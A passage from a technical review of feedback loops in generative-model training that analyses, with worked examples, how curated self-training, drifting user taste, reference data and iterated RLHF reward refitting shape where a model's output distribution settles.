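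The policy therefore depends on the sum of all past rewards, with the oldest counting as much as the newest. Equivalently, $p_T$ is the best policy under the RLHF objective for the average of the past rewards, with KL weight $\kappa = 1/(\tau T)$. If the reward changes after many rounds, the policy adapts slowly. Suppose two outputs start equally likely and the reward favours the first by 1 for ten rounds. The second then makes up about one output in 22,000. If the reward now favours the second by 1, it takes another ten rounds for the two to become equally likely again. In a real run that trains on a few thousand picks a round, the second output would probably be missing from the picks, and the model might never recover it.

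Suppose the reward gap between two outputs alternates between +1 and −1. Starting from an even split, the first output's log odds go 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., so its share alternates between 50% and 73% forever. The policy never converges, even though the average reward gap is zero. A coupled loop can produce the same cycle without an external schedule. This happens if users tire of whichever output is common, so that the gap is +1 when the first output's share is at most 50% and −1 otherwise.

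The cycle is exact only in the large-$K$ limit. With a finite number of candidates and reward gaps that alternate on a fixed schedule, a rare output loses slightly more in rounds when its reward is lower than it gains in rounds when its reward is higher. With two candidates, a gap of 1 multiplies a very rare output's share by about 1.46 when its reward is higher and 0.54 when it is lower, a net factor of 0.79 over the two rounds. The policy drifts towards a single output. From an even split, the output that the reward favours first reaches 99% after about 70 rounds, although neither output has an advantage on average.

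If the reward gap shrinks to zero, the final policy depends on how the gap shrank, so the final reward is not enough to predict it. If the gap starts at 1 and halves every round, its total is 2, and the policy goes from an even split to 88% for the favoured output. If the gap shrinks by only a tenth each round, the total is 10 and the favoured output ends at 99.995%. With gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total grows without limit, and the favoured output's share approaches 100%. The first two end states are also unstable, because nothing in the loop restores the split if a disturbance changes it while the rewards are equal.

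The order in which different people select can also matter. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies two constant rewards applied in turn, a model owner's and the public's. By its theorem, if the two share any favourite outputs, only those outputs survive. If they share none, only the owner's favourites that the public likes best survive. In this setup, the owner's selection directly determines what the next model learns, while the public's selection enters through a growing public dataset.

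The result is different if both selections act on the policy itself, one after the other. By the accumulated-reward identity, the survivors are then the outputs with the highest sum of the two rewards. Suppose that the owner scores three outputs at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the public scores them at 0, 0.9 and 1. The second output survives with a total of 1.8, although neither the owner nor the public scores it highest. So even with only two rewards in rotation, there is no single set of best outputs for the fixed-reward theorem to refer to.

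### A small permanent change in the reward

Zhao and colleagues ask how far a small change in the reward moves the policy. They add a function $\Delta r(x)$, with values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, to the reward in every round and compare the altered loop with the original.

Theorem 5.2 covers loops without reference data. Suppose the initial policy sometimes produces outputs whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best but not equal to it. Then some change of size $\varepsilon$ to the reward gives a limit that shares no outputs with the original limit, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The proof constructs such a change by raising the rewards of the near-best outputs to the original maximum and lowering those of the original best outputs by $\varepsilon$. Since the loop keeps only the outputs with the highest reward, the near-best outputs replace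 the original best ones.

A small change in the reward can completely change where the policy ends up. In their experiment with eight clusters, Ferbach and colleagues gave every point within distance 1 of a chosen centre the same top reward. Outside this disc, the reward fell by 10 for each unit of distance. Suppose we lower the reward inside the disc by 0.01 and raise it to the old maximum at every point outside where an increase of at most 0.01 is enough. In the idealised loop, the policy then leaves the disc and ends up entirely on a ring around it that is 0.001 units wide.

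Zhao and colleagues describe these loops as unstable under arbitrarily small changes in the reward. This instability requires outputs with scores arbitrarily close to the best, as in this example. If the list of outputs is finite and the best one leads by 0.1, changing the reward by less than 0.05 cannot change which output scores highest.

Even when the limit is unstable, the policy may take a long time to move. For example, suppose two equally good outputs start with equal probability, and one then gains a reward advantage of 0.01. In the large-$K$ limit, the accumulated-reward identity implies that the log-odds of the favoured output rise by 0.01 a round. That output reaches 99% when its log-odds reach $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, after about 460 rounds. It takes about 610 rounds with four candidates and about 920 with two. This example is slightly outside Theorem 5.2, which requires the runner-up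 to be strictly worse. The original limit here is an even split, so the distance between the limits is 1/2 rather than 1.

People would choose the favoured output in 50.25% of comparisons. It would take about 160,000 comparisons for this rate to differ from 50% by two standard errors. Yet the loop amplifies this small preference until the favoured output almost completely dominates. After 20 rounds, its share would still be only 55%, so an experiment of that length could easily miss the effect.

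Reference data removes this sensitivity. Theorem 5.3 applies when the contraction factor for finite $K$, $\rho = K\eta$, is below 1. If $D_t$ is the distance between the altered and original policies at round $t$, the proof shows that

$$D_{t+1} \le \rho D_t + \frac{\rho\varepsilon}{4}.$$

The first term is what remains of the old difference. The second comes from applying two different rewards to the same policy, which changes each curation weight by at most $K\varepsilon/2$. Summing over rounds gives $D_t \le \rho\varepsilon/(4(1-\rho))$ at every round and in the limit. With two candidates and a third of the training data curated, this bound is $\varepsilon/2$, so a reward change of 0.01 moves the policy by at most half a percentage point. The effect is much smaller in the example with two equally good outputs and even reference data, where a direct calculation shows that the favoured output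 settles at about 50.06%.

Theorem 5.4 covers infinitely many candidates with reference data. The largest distance over all rounds shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, provided a condition on the reference share holds for every small change in the reward. The theorem gives no rate. Zhao and colleagues use "superalignment" for a loop that is stable in this sense and also improves on its initial average reward. The term usually refers to the much broader problem of aligning AI systems that are more capable than people.

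### A contraction for every fixed reward is not enough

In Theorem 5.3, $\Delta r$ is the same in every round. The proof would still work if it varied, because the inequality for $D_{t+1}$ only uses the size of $\Delta r$. So if a moving reward always stays within $\varepsilon$ of some fixed $r$, the policy stays within $\rho\varepsilon/(4(1-\rho))$ of the fixed-reward path, even if the reward responds to the policy. But this bound is large when the reward moves far, and it does not show that the policy converges.

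Two small examples show what can go wrong when the reward moves. Both have two outputs and two candidates, with a third of the training data curated and the reference data split evenly between the outputs. For any fixed reward, the loop is a contraction with factor at most 2/3. The first output's share settles at 55.7% with a constant reward gap of +1, and at 44.3% with a constant gap of −1.

Suppose first that users like whichever output is more common, so the gap is +1 when the first output has more than half of the total and −1 when it has less. Then 55.7% and 44.3% are both joint fixed points, and which one the loop reaches depends on the starting split. The update therefore cannot be a contraction, because a contraction has at most one fixed point.

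If users instead tire of whichever output is more common, the loop has no joint fixed point. A gap of +1 moves the first output's share towards 55.7%, but as soon as the share passes 50%, the gap switches to −1 and moves it back. The share cycles permanently between about 47% and 53%. Reference data makes the swings smaller than in the earlier cycle between 50% and 73%, but does not remove them.

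In both cases, each reward defines a contraction towards its own fixed point, but the loop keeps changing which reward applies. Two nearby policies on opposite sides of 50% get opposite rewards, and the next round can push them further apart. The contraction theorem for a fixed reward does not cover this case, since it applies only to two policies under the same reward.

### A bound on how strongly the reward responds

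The missing assumption is a limit on how much the reward can change when the policy changes. Suppose that the reward is a function of the current policy, and that two policies at total variation distance $d$ always give rewards that differ by at most $Md$ on any output. One round then leaves the two policies at a distance of at most

$$\rho d + \frac{\rho\tau}{4}\,Md = \rho\left(1+\frac{\tau M}{4}\right)d.$$

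The first term is the contraction of Zhao and colleagues for a fixed reward, and the second is their bound on the effect of a changed reward, with $Md$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ restored. The coupled loop is therefore a contraction if

$$K\eta\left(1+\frac{\tau M}{4}\right) < 1.$$

When the condition holds, the loop has exactly one joint fixed point and converges to it from every starting point. In the two examples above, the reward jumps at 50%, so no finite $M$ exists and the condition fails.

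Most rewards also depend on their own past. Suppose that one reward update turns a difference $R$ between two rewards, together with a distance $d'$ between the two new policies, into a difference of at most $cR + md'$, with $c < 1$. The policy and reward distances then both shrink, under a suitably weighted sum of the two, if

$$\frac{\rho\tau m}{4} < (1-\rho)(1-c).$$

This is the previous condition with $M = m/(1-c)$, the total response of the reward to a lasting change in the policy. If the reward moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards its target in each round, then $m$ and $1-c$ are both proportional to $\beta$, so $\beta$ cancels in $M$. Slower adaptation therefore does not make the condition easier to meet, because a slow reward eventually moves just as far.

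The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. With two candidates, a third of the data curated and evenly split reference data, it requires $M < 2$. For two outputs, this means the reward gap can grow by up to 0.04 for each percentage point the first output gains. But if the gap is zero at an even split and grows in proportion to the first output's lead, the even split remains stable until the gap grows by 0.16 for each percentage point the first output gains.

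The condition also becomes useless as $K$ grows, because it requires a curated share below $1/K$. Zhao and colleagues' analysis for infinitely many candidates does not supply a replacement. Their one-round inequality bounds the new distance in the Hilbert projective metric by the old distance plus $2\varepsilon$. It does not multiply the old distance by a factor below 1, so the effects of a changing reward could build up.

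For taste that drifts towards the average features of the outputs, as in the model of Wei and colleagues, $M$ is at most 2, because the average features of two policies at total variation distance $d$ differ by at most $2d$. The condition becomes $K\eta(1+\tau/2) < 1$. With four candidates and $\tau = 1$, the curated share must be below one sixth, compared with one quarter when taste is fixed. Wei and colleagues' theorem has different constants but the same structure, with a condition for fixed taste plus a term for the movement of taste.

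## When taste drifts towards what the model produces

Wei and colleagues prove that a coupled loop can converge when users' taste drifts, at the adaptation rate $\beta$, towards the average features of the model's outputs. The loop has many possible end states without reference data, but enough reference data leaves exactly one. But the theorem requires so much reference data that it covers none of the paper's experiments with curation. As in the previous section, calculations without a named source are original and have not been peer reviewed.

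### Lock-in without reference data

The earlier example, in which the policy draws only cats and users' taste matches cats exactly, is one case of Theorem 3.2. For any output $x$, a policy that produces only $x$ and a taste equal to its features $\varphi(x)$ form a joint fixed point, so a loop with $n$ possible outputs has at least $n$ of them.

Mixtures can be joint fixed points too. Suppose the features of different outputs are orthogonal (their inner products are zero). Once taste matches the policy, each output's reward equals its share. All outputs in the mixture must have equal rewards at a fixed point, so their shares must also be equal. With ten orthogonal classes there are 1,023 joint fixed points, one for an even mixture over each non-empty set of classes, but only the ten with a single class are stable.

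Theorem 3.3 proves the stability of these single-output states. For an output $x$, let $\gamma$ be 1 minus the largest inner product between $\varphi(x)$ and the features of any other output. This is the lead that $x$ has over its closest rival when taste matches $x$ exactly. The theorem also uses a bound on how strongly one round of selection acts. If one output's reward is at least $r$ below another's, the ratio of its share to the other's shrinks at least by the factor

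$$\lambda_K(r) = 1-\frac{(1-e^{-\tau r})(K-1)}{e^{2\tau}+K-1}.$$

The loop converges to $x$ alone if the taste starts within $\gamma/4$ of $\varphi(x)$ and the combined share of all other outputs starts at or below some $\varepsilon$ smaller than each of $1/2$, $\gamma/8$ and $1-\lambda_K(\gamma/2)$.

The proof shows that the loop can't leave this region. A taste within $\gamma/4$ of $\varphi(x)$ gives $x$ a lead of at least $\gamma/2$ over every rival, so selection shrinks the rivals' combined share by at least the factor $\lambda_K(\gamma/2)/(1-\varepsilon)$. The average features are then within $2\varepsilon \le \gamma/4$ of $\varphi(x)$, so a taste that moves towards them also stays within $\gamma/4$ of $\varphi(x)$. As the rivals' share vanishes, the average features approach $\varphi(x)$, and so does taste.

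With orthogonal features, $\tau = 1$ and very many candidates, the theorem requires $x$ to start with more than 87.5% of the outputs, and the other outputs' combined share then shrinks by at least 30% a round. With four candidates and $\tau = 5$, it requires about 99.99%. These conditions are much stricter than necessary. With two orthogonal outputs and very many candidates, the loop locks in whenever the policy and the taste both favour the same output, however slightly.

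If the model and its users start with opposite preferences, the adaptation rate $\beta$ determines whether the model comes to match the users' original taste or the users adopt the model's initial bias. Suppose a model draws airplanes 99% of the time, its users initially like only cats, and $\tau = 1$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the users' taste barely changes while selection replaces airplanes with cats. Cats are in the majority after five rounds, and the loop ends with only cats. At $\beta = 0.3$, the users come to prefer airplanes by the third round, when 96% of the pictures still show them, and the loop ends with only airplanes.

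Corollary 3.5 covers outputs with identical features. Two such outputs, $x$ and $x'$, have the same reward under every taste, and any mixture of them is a joint fixed point. If a policy that produces only $x$ is disturbed to include a little $x'$, it doesn't return to producing only $x$, but the disturbance doesn't grow either. If we count the two as one output, Theorem 3.3 still applies to their combined share. In the image experiments, where the features are class probabilities, the loop can therefore settle on a class without settling on a single image from that class.

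Outputs with nearly identical features cause more trouble in a continuous space, such as images described by embeddings. The paper states a version of Theorem 3.3 for such spaces, but its assumptions can hold only for an output with no close neighbours. They require the outputs nearest to $x$ to outscore everything outside a small region, for a range of tastes around $\varphi(x)$. That range includes $\varphi(x')$ for any neighbour $x'$ just outside the region, and users with that taste like $x'$ best, so the requirement fails. The policy may still narrow to a single image, but a slight change in taste can change which one.

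### The convergence theorem and its range

With reference data, Wei and colleagues use a contraction argument. They first bound how far one round of selection can push two loops apart. If two policies are at total variation distance $d$ and their users have the same taste, the distributions of picks are at distance at most $L_p d$. If the policies are the same but the tastes differ by $R$, the picks are at distance at most $L_w R$. The constants are

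$$L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

Since picks make up a share $\eta$ of the training data, the new distances satisfy

$$d' \le \eta L_p\, d + \eta L_w R, \qquad R' \le (1-\beta)R + 2\beta d'.$$

Theorem 3.9 combines these inequalities. If $\eta(L_p + 2L_w) < 1$, a suitably weighted sum of the two distances shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. The loop is then a contraction with a single, globally stable joint fixed point. The corresponding condition for a constant taste is $\eta L_p < 1$, so drift adds the term $2L_w$. The condition with drift, like the one derived earlier, does not depend on the adaptation rate.

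At $\tau = 1$, $L_p$ is about 139 and $L_w$ is about 109, so the curated share must be below 0.0028. In a training set of 5,000 images, that limit is 14 picks. At $\tau = 5$, the limit is about $10^{-10}$, which would allow one pick every two million rounds in a training set of the same size.

The limit is so low because the constants are set for the worst case at every step. Rewards range from −1 to 1, so at $\tau = 5$ the factor $e^{\tau r}$ can differ 22,000-fold between two outputs, and the bounds use the square of that ratio. The stated constants are twice as large as the paper's proof requires, but doubling the permitted share to correct for this would change little.

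For small candidate sets, the condition derived earlier from the bounds of Zhao and colleagues, $K\eta(1+\tau/2) < 1$, is much weaker. It allows a curated share of up to 7% with four candidates at $\tau = 5$. The constants of Wei and colleagues, however, don't depend on $K$, so their theorem also covers the large-$K$ limit.

### Two outputs, worked out in full

Neither condition shows what happens when it fails. The smallest example does. Take two outputs with orthogonal features, reference data split evenly between them, and infinitely many candidates. Let $s$ be the first output's lead in share, so its share is $(1+s)/2$, and let $g$ be its lead in reward. Selection adds $\tau g$ to the log-odds of the first output, and reference data then multiplies the resulting lead by $\eta$:

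$$s_{t+1} = \eta \tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(s_t) + \frac{\tau g_t}{2}\right), \qquad g_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, s_{t+1}.$$

The balanced state $s = g = 0$ is always a joint fixed point. Near it, the first equation becomes $s_{t+1} \approx \eta(s_t + \tau g_t/2)$, so one round is approximately multiplication by the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \eta & \eta\tau/2 \\ \beta\eta & 1-\beta+\beta\eta\tau/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

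Small disturbances die out if both eigenvalues of $J$ are below 1. The eigenvalues are real and not negative, their product is $\eta(1-\beta)$, and

$$(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2) = \beta\left(1-\eta-\frac{\eta\tau}{2}\right).$$

Because the product of the eigenvalues is below 1, they can't both exceed 1. The balanced state is therefore stable if the right-hand side is positive, which means $\eta < 2/(2+\tau)$, and unstable if $\eta$ is larger. The adaptation rate multiplies the whole expression and doesn't affect its sign. At $\tau = 1$ the threshold is a curated share of 2/3, and at $\tau = 5$ it is 2/7, or about 29%. (With two candidates instead of infinitely many, it rises to $4/(4+\tau)$, or 44% at $\tau = 5$.)

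For the other joint fixed points, set $g = s$ in the first equation:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(s/\eta) - \operatorname{artanh}(s) = \frac{\tau s}{2}.$$

For positive $s$, the left side divided by $s$ rises steadily from $1/\eta - 1$ to infinity. The equation therefore has one positive solution if $1/\eta - 1 < \tau/2$, that is, if $\eta > 2/(2+\tau)$, and none otherwise. By symmetry, the positive solution has a matching negative one. Linearising around these outer points shows that they are stable whenever they exist. At $\tau = 5$, the first output's share at each joint fixed point is as follows.

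| Curated share $\eta$ | Joint fixed points | Stable ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 44%, 50%, 56% | 44%, 56% |
| 0.5 | 27%, 50%, 73% | 27%, 73% |
| 0.8 | 10%, 50%, 90% | 10%, 90% |
| 1 | 0%, 50%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

We can check the entry for $\eta = 0.5$. At a share of 73.3%, the odds of the first output are 2.74, and users whose taste has caught up give it a reward lead of 0.466. Selection multiplies the odds by $e^{5 \times 0.466} \approx 10.3$, so the first output makes up 96.6% of the picks. Half of 96.6%, plus 25% from the reference data, gives 73.3% again.

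If we freeze the taste at any value, the loop has only one fixed point. A frozen lead of 0.466 puts it at 73%, no lead puts it at 50%, and a lead of −0.466 puts it at 27%. The extra joint fixed points exist only because taste follows the policy. A developer who tested the loop with users whose taste stays constant would find a single end state every time and could wrongly conclude that the starting point doesn't matter.

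Below the threshold, the balanced state is globally stable. A larger lead in share or in reward always produces larger leads in the next round, so every path lies between the paths from the two extreme starts, and both of those end at the balanced state. Above the threshold, if policy and taste favor the same output, the loop goes to the outer point on that side. If they favor different outputs, the result again depends on $\beta$. In one example, $\tau = 5$, $\eta = 0.5$, the first output starts with a 70% share, and users start with a slight preference of 0.1 for the second. The first output ends at 27% if $\beta$ is 0.01 or 0.3, and at 73% if $\beta$ is 0.6.

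The instability is also harder to detect when the adaptation rate $\beta$ is low. At $\tau = 5$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a small lead grows by about 31% a round when $\beta = 0.3$, but by only 1.5% a round when $\beta = 0.01$. In 20 rounds at the slower rate, a lead of one percentage point would grow to 1.3 points, an increase that sampling noise could easily hide.

### What the experiments tested

Wei and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained image generator. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 candidates, simulated users selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the generator for 1,000 steps on 5,000 images mixed according to $\eta$. The features were a classifier's probabilities for the ten classes. The main settings were $\tau = 5$, $\beta = 0.01$ and the large-$K$ form of selection.

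Without reference data, users who initially liked only airplanes drove the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95%, and users who initially liked only cats drove the same generator towards cats. With $\eta = 0.1$ and real photographs split evenly between the classes, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. According to the paper, this agrees with Theorem 3.9, which predicts the same end state regardless of the starting point.

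But a curated share of 0.1 is about a billion times the theorem's limit at $\tau = 5$. The near-equal classes also have a simpler explanation. Reference photographs of each class make up at least 9% of the training data, and the picks add at most 10 percentage points, so an ideal generator keeps every class between 9% and 19% whatever users prefer. A loop with several end states would therefore produce similar results.

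Taste also didn't have time to adapt. After 20 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$, the starting value still has a weight of $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, in the taste vector. The tastes of the airplane lovers and the cat lovers would still be more than four fifths as far apart as at the start, so the two runs can't have reached a common joint fixed point. The paper notes that taste evolved similarly at all values of $\eta$ because $\beta$ was small, so these runs in effect test a loop with nearly constant taste.

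The stability calculation extends to $n$ orthogonal classes, with a threshold of $\eta = n/(n+\tau)$. For ten classes and $\tau = 5$, the even mixture is stable up to $\eta = 2/3$. At $\eta = 0.5$, a policy with about 50% airplanes and a taste that matches it also form a stable joint fixed point, which the ideal loop reaches if users start by liking only airplanes. The appendix reports a run with these settings in which airplanes leveled off at around 50%. A taste frozen at its initial value would give 55%, so a single short run is not enough to distinguish this fixed point from a frozen taste.

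At $\eta = 0.2$, the short run may even give the wrong impression of the end state. The appendix reports only that airplanes stayed below 50% and that the other classes stayed above 8%. In the ideal loop, the share of airplanes rises to about 27% within a few rounds because the users still like them. Taste then drifts towards the more varied output, the airplanes lose their advantage, and all classes return to 10%, which takes roughly 300 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$.

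One of the appendix runs used a fast adaptation rate, $\beta = 0.3$, which leaves less than 0.1% of the starting taste after 20 rounds. The users' preference for airplanes weakened at first, because the output it followed was still varied. As airplanes became more common, the preference for them strengthened again, and the generator concentrated on them more slowly than at $\beta = 0.01$. This is the clearest demonstration of the feedback in the paper. However, neither this run nor any other reported in the paper combines fast drift with reference data, the case in which the theory predicts either one end state or several.

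The real loops also moved much more slowly than the idealised update. With $\tau = 5$ and unlimited candidates, one ideal round would take airplanes from 10% to 94%. At $\tau = 1$, five ideal rounds would do the same, but in the appendix run the classes were still close to balanced after 20 rounds. A thousand fine-tuning steps are probably too few for the generator to come close to matching its new training mixture. If users can pick each candidate only once, choosing 5,000 out of 10,000 can also at most double a class's share. The experiments therefore support the direction of change the theory predicts, but provide little evidence about its speed.

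Lock-in itself was consistent across models. A second type of image generator produced 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in three independent runs. GPT-2, a small language model, produced over 90% sports stories after ten rounds of selection by simulated users who initially liked sports, and it locked into science and technology when the users liked that instead.

### Choosing the reference data

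Reference data affects the end state, so Wei and colleagues ask which data to buy. Each class has a price per real example, and the developer sets a minimum share that some classes must keep. Their algorithm tries a grid of values for $\eta$ and, for each, solves a linear program for the cheapest suitable reference distribution.

The guarantee behind it comes from the policy update. The picks can't contribute a negative amount, so

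$$p_{t+1}(x) \ge (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

A training set in which real frogs make up 8% is enough to keep frogs at 8%. The paper states its guarantee for the unique joint fixed point and for $\eta$ within the range of Theorem 3.9, but the inequality holds in every round, for any reward and any $\eta$, whether or not the loop converges. It is therefore the paper's most dependable result for a coupled loop.

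In the main test, users initially liked only airplanes. Frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to keep an 8% share. Images of these four classes cost between 25 and 30 each, while images of airplanes and automobiles cost 1. The table gives the cost of real images per round and the shares after 20 rounds.

| Reference data | $\eta$ | Cost | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
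| Uniform | 0.50 | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed mixture met all four targets and cost a third less than the uniform mixture that also met them. The 400 real images of each protected class (eight per cent of 5,000) cost 44,000 in total, whatever the value of $\eta$. The saving comes from using fewer real images of classes that nobody asked to protect, which make up almost all the rest of the uniform mixture. The designed mixture contains no real images of birds, cats, deer, dogs or airplanes, so those classes depend entirely on users continuing to pick them.

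The inequality assumes that the model reproduces its training mixture, and GPT-2 didn't. Even when trained only on news stories spread evenly across topics, it produced some topics more often than others. The researchers aimed for 15% world news and raised the share of real stories about world news in the training data to about 40%, but the model still produced only 14%.

### Other ways for taste to respond

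In an appendix, Wei and colleagues outline three changes to how taste moves but do not prove convergence for any of them. In the first, users respond nonlinearly. They might react less than proportionally when the output is very far from their taste, or adapt faster to content already close to it. The single-output states remain joint fixed points as long as taste stops moving once it matches the output.

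If the response stops only at an exact match, the joint fixed points stay the same, because they depend on where taste settles and not on how it gets there. In the two-output example, the threshold $2/(2+\tau)$ also stays the same, provided that taste never overshoots its target, because near the balanced state such a response acts like a different adaptation rate, and the adaptation rate cancels. The convergence theorem changes. If one update multiplies a difference in taste by at most $a$ and a difference in average features by at most $b$, with $a < 1$, the same proof gives the condition $\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w\, b/(1-a)) < 1$. For the original drift, $b = 1-a = \beta$.

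Taste could also change at random, for example if a user moves towards the features of one output they happened to see. On average, this gives the same change as the original update. Without reference data, an unlucky sequence of outputs could then move the loop from one end state to another, and the paper does not determine how likely this is.

The paper's remaining extension divides users into groups with separate tastes who all select from, and adapt to, the same model, to find out whether their tastes converge or stay apart. If the groups adapt at the same rate, they all move towards the same average features, so the difference between two groups' tastes is multiplied by $1-\beta$ in each round, regardless of the policy. If the rates differ, the groups must still agree at any joint fixed point, since each taste has to equal the average features there. Falahati and colleagues showed that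 two groups with constant rewards can preserve two kinds of output, but under this kind of drift the disagreement that sustains the variety eventually disappears.

### Evidence that people's taste drifts

All of this depends on people coming to like what a model shows them. Wei and colleagues support that assumption mainly with studies of writing. One of these, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), found that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the assigned question. Models also changed the meaning of essays when asked only to correct the grammar. These results show that models alter what people submit, which matters if the text later becomes training data, but they don't show that the writers came to prefer the altered version.

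Changes in vocabulary are also indirect evidence of a change in taste, because speakers may pick up a word without preferring it to the alternatives. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined how often speakers on science and technology podcasts used the words most characteristic of ChatGPT. Of 36 such words, 15 showed a credible change in frequency, relative to a synthetic comparison series, when ChatGPT was released.

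The gradual movement in the model resembles another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, in which participants judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. A network trained on slightly biased human answers called 65% of the sets sad, although only half were. New participants gave their own answer to each set before seeing the network's. The share they called sad rose from 49.9% before the exposure to 61.4% in the last block, about three quarters of the way to the network's 65%. Participants who interacted with other people's answers showed no such rise. But this task has a correct answer, and people who defer to a machine on a question of fact may not do so on a question of taste.

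Other studies measure preferences more directly, but mostly preferences about AI systems themselves. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with every session and felt closer to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that receiving support from an AI shifted people's later preferences even when they had not chosen that support. In its laboratory studies, participants stated their preference right after the conversation, and the paper warns that the shift may not last. A three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that flattering chatbots changed how people experienced conversations with other humans. None of these studies measures whether people's taste for particular features moves towards the average of a model's outputs.

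The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that preferences drift constantly, even while an annotator works through a series of examples. It doesn't claim that they drift towards the model, and there is evidence of the opposite. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a personal relationship with its users and followed the users for a month. They found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, but the appeal declined with exposure. The paper concludes that the short-term preferences usually used for training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour later.

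The direction of drift matters more for stability than its speed. Suppose that in the two-output example taste moves towards the opposite of the average features, so users gradually tire of whatever is common. The balanced state at $\tau = 5$ is then stable at every curated share, even without reference data, as long as $\beta$ is below about 0.89. With slow adaptation, the two outputs' shares swing around an even split before settling there.

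## When the reward model is refitted on the policy's outputs

In iterative RLHF, each new policy changes the comparisons that developers use to refit the reward model, so the reward can change even if people's preferences stay the same. As before, calculations without a named source are original and have not been peer reviewed.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) train a new reward model from the same initial network in every round, then optimise the policy against it with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Developers also have to decide which earlier comparisons to keep, whether to combine the new reward model with older ones, and which policy to start from.

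For a single prompt, an exact policy update again gives the best policy under the RLHF objective:

$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r_t(x)/\kappa}.$$

### When refitting changes nothing

Suppose annotators choose according to a Bradley-Terry rule with an unchanging reward $r^*$. For each pair of answers, the fitting loss is smallest when the fitted reward gap equals the gap in $r^*$. Since $r^*$ achieves this for every pair, it minimizes the total loss no matter how often the policy produces each pair. If the policy gives every output some probability, the only other rewards that fit as well are $r^*$ plus a constant, and a constant affects neither curation nor RLHF.

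The first refit therefore recovers $r^*$, and later refits return the same reward. With a fixed reference policy, the policy also stops changing after that round. If developers use the fitted reward for curation instead, the loop has a fixed reward from then on, and the theorems of Ferbach and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues apply.

This harmless case occurs only when the reward model can represent $r^*$, the data are unlimited, the policy still produces every output, and the labels don't depend on the policy. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

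### A reward model that is too simple

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with lengths 0, 1 and 2. People's rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 0, so they prefer the medium answer to either of the others 73% of the time. The reward model can only score an answer as $w$ times its length.

No value of $w$ reproduces these preferences, and the best fit depends on which answers the policy produces. If nearly all comparisons are between short and medium answers, the fit is close to $w = 1$, which ranks long answers highest. If nearly all are between medium and long answers, it is close to $w = -1$, which ranks short answers highest. If short and long answers are equally common, the fit is $w = 0$.

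In this example, the loop has unlimited data, an even reference policy and $\kappa = 0.1$, and the reward model is refitted only on the newest comparisons. The first policy gives 40% short answers, 30% medium and 30% long. The first fit is $w = 0.04$, and the next policy gives 47% long answers. The second fit is $w = -0.12$, which leads to 73% short answers. The third is $w = 0.39$, which leads to 98% long answers. From then on, the policy alternates between more than 99.9% short answers and more than 99.9% long answers, while medium answers, which people like best, make up less than 0.01%.

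A stronger KL penalty stops the swings. The even split is stable when $\kappa$ is above about 0.31, and at $\kappa = 1$ the loop reaches it from any starting point. But the reward at the even split is zero for all three answers, so training makes the policy no better than the reference.

### Too few comparisons, missing outputs and shifting labels

With finite data, even a reward model that could represent $r^*$ will estimate it with a small error. If annotators compare two equally good answers 1,000 times, the standard error of the fitted reward gap is about 0.06. At $\kappa = 0.1$, a gap of that size shifts the policy from an even split between the two answers to 65–35. If each refit uses only new comparisons, each has a new error, so the policy keeps fluctuating.

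The problem is worse for outputs that the policy rarely produces. Suppose that one answer's reward is 1 lower than another's, the reference policy produces both equally often, and $\kappa = 0.1$. After the first correct refit, the worse answer appears about once in 22,000 outputs. The next 1,000 pairs then have a 91% chance of not containing it, in which case a reward model trained from scratch on those pairs learns nothing about the difference in reward.

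The outcome then depends on how the reward model scores answers missing from its training data. If it gives both answers the same default score, the policy returns to an even split, the annotators see the worse answer again, and the cycle repeats. If it gives missing answers a low score, the worse answer does not return. But a good answer that received a low score through an early sampling error would not return either, and no later comparison would correct the mistake.

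Finally, the annotators' standard may itself depend on the policy, as in the previous section. Each refit can then recover the current standard perfectly, and the reward still moves from round to round.

### Performative prediction

A general theory covers models that change their own training data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, use the example of a bank that charges applicants more if it thinks they will default, which makes default more likely. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining fits the next model to that data:

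$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it induces returns the same model. Wolf and colleagues apply this definition to iterated RLHF by letting $\theta$ be the reward model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the comparisons of outputs from the policy trained on that reward. A performatively stable reward model and its policy then form a joint fixed point.

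Theorem 3.5 makes three assumptions:

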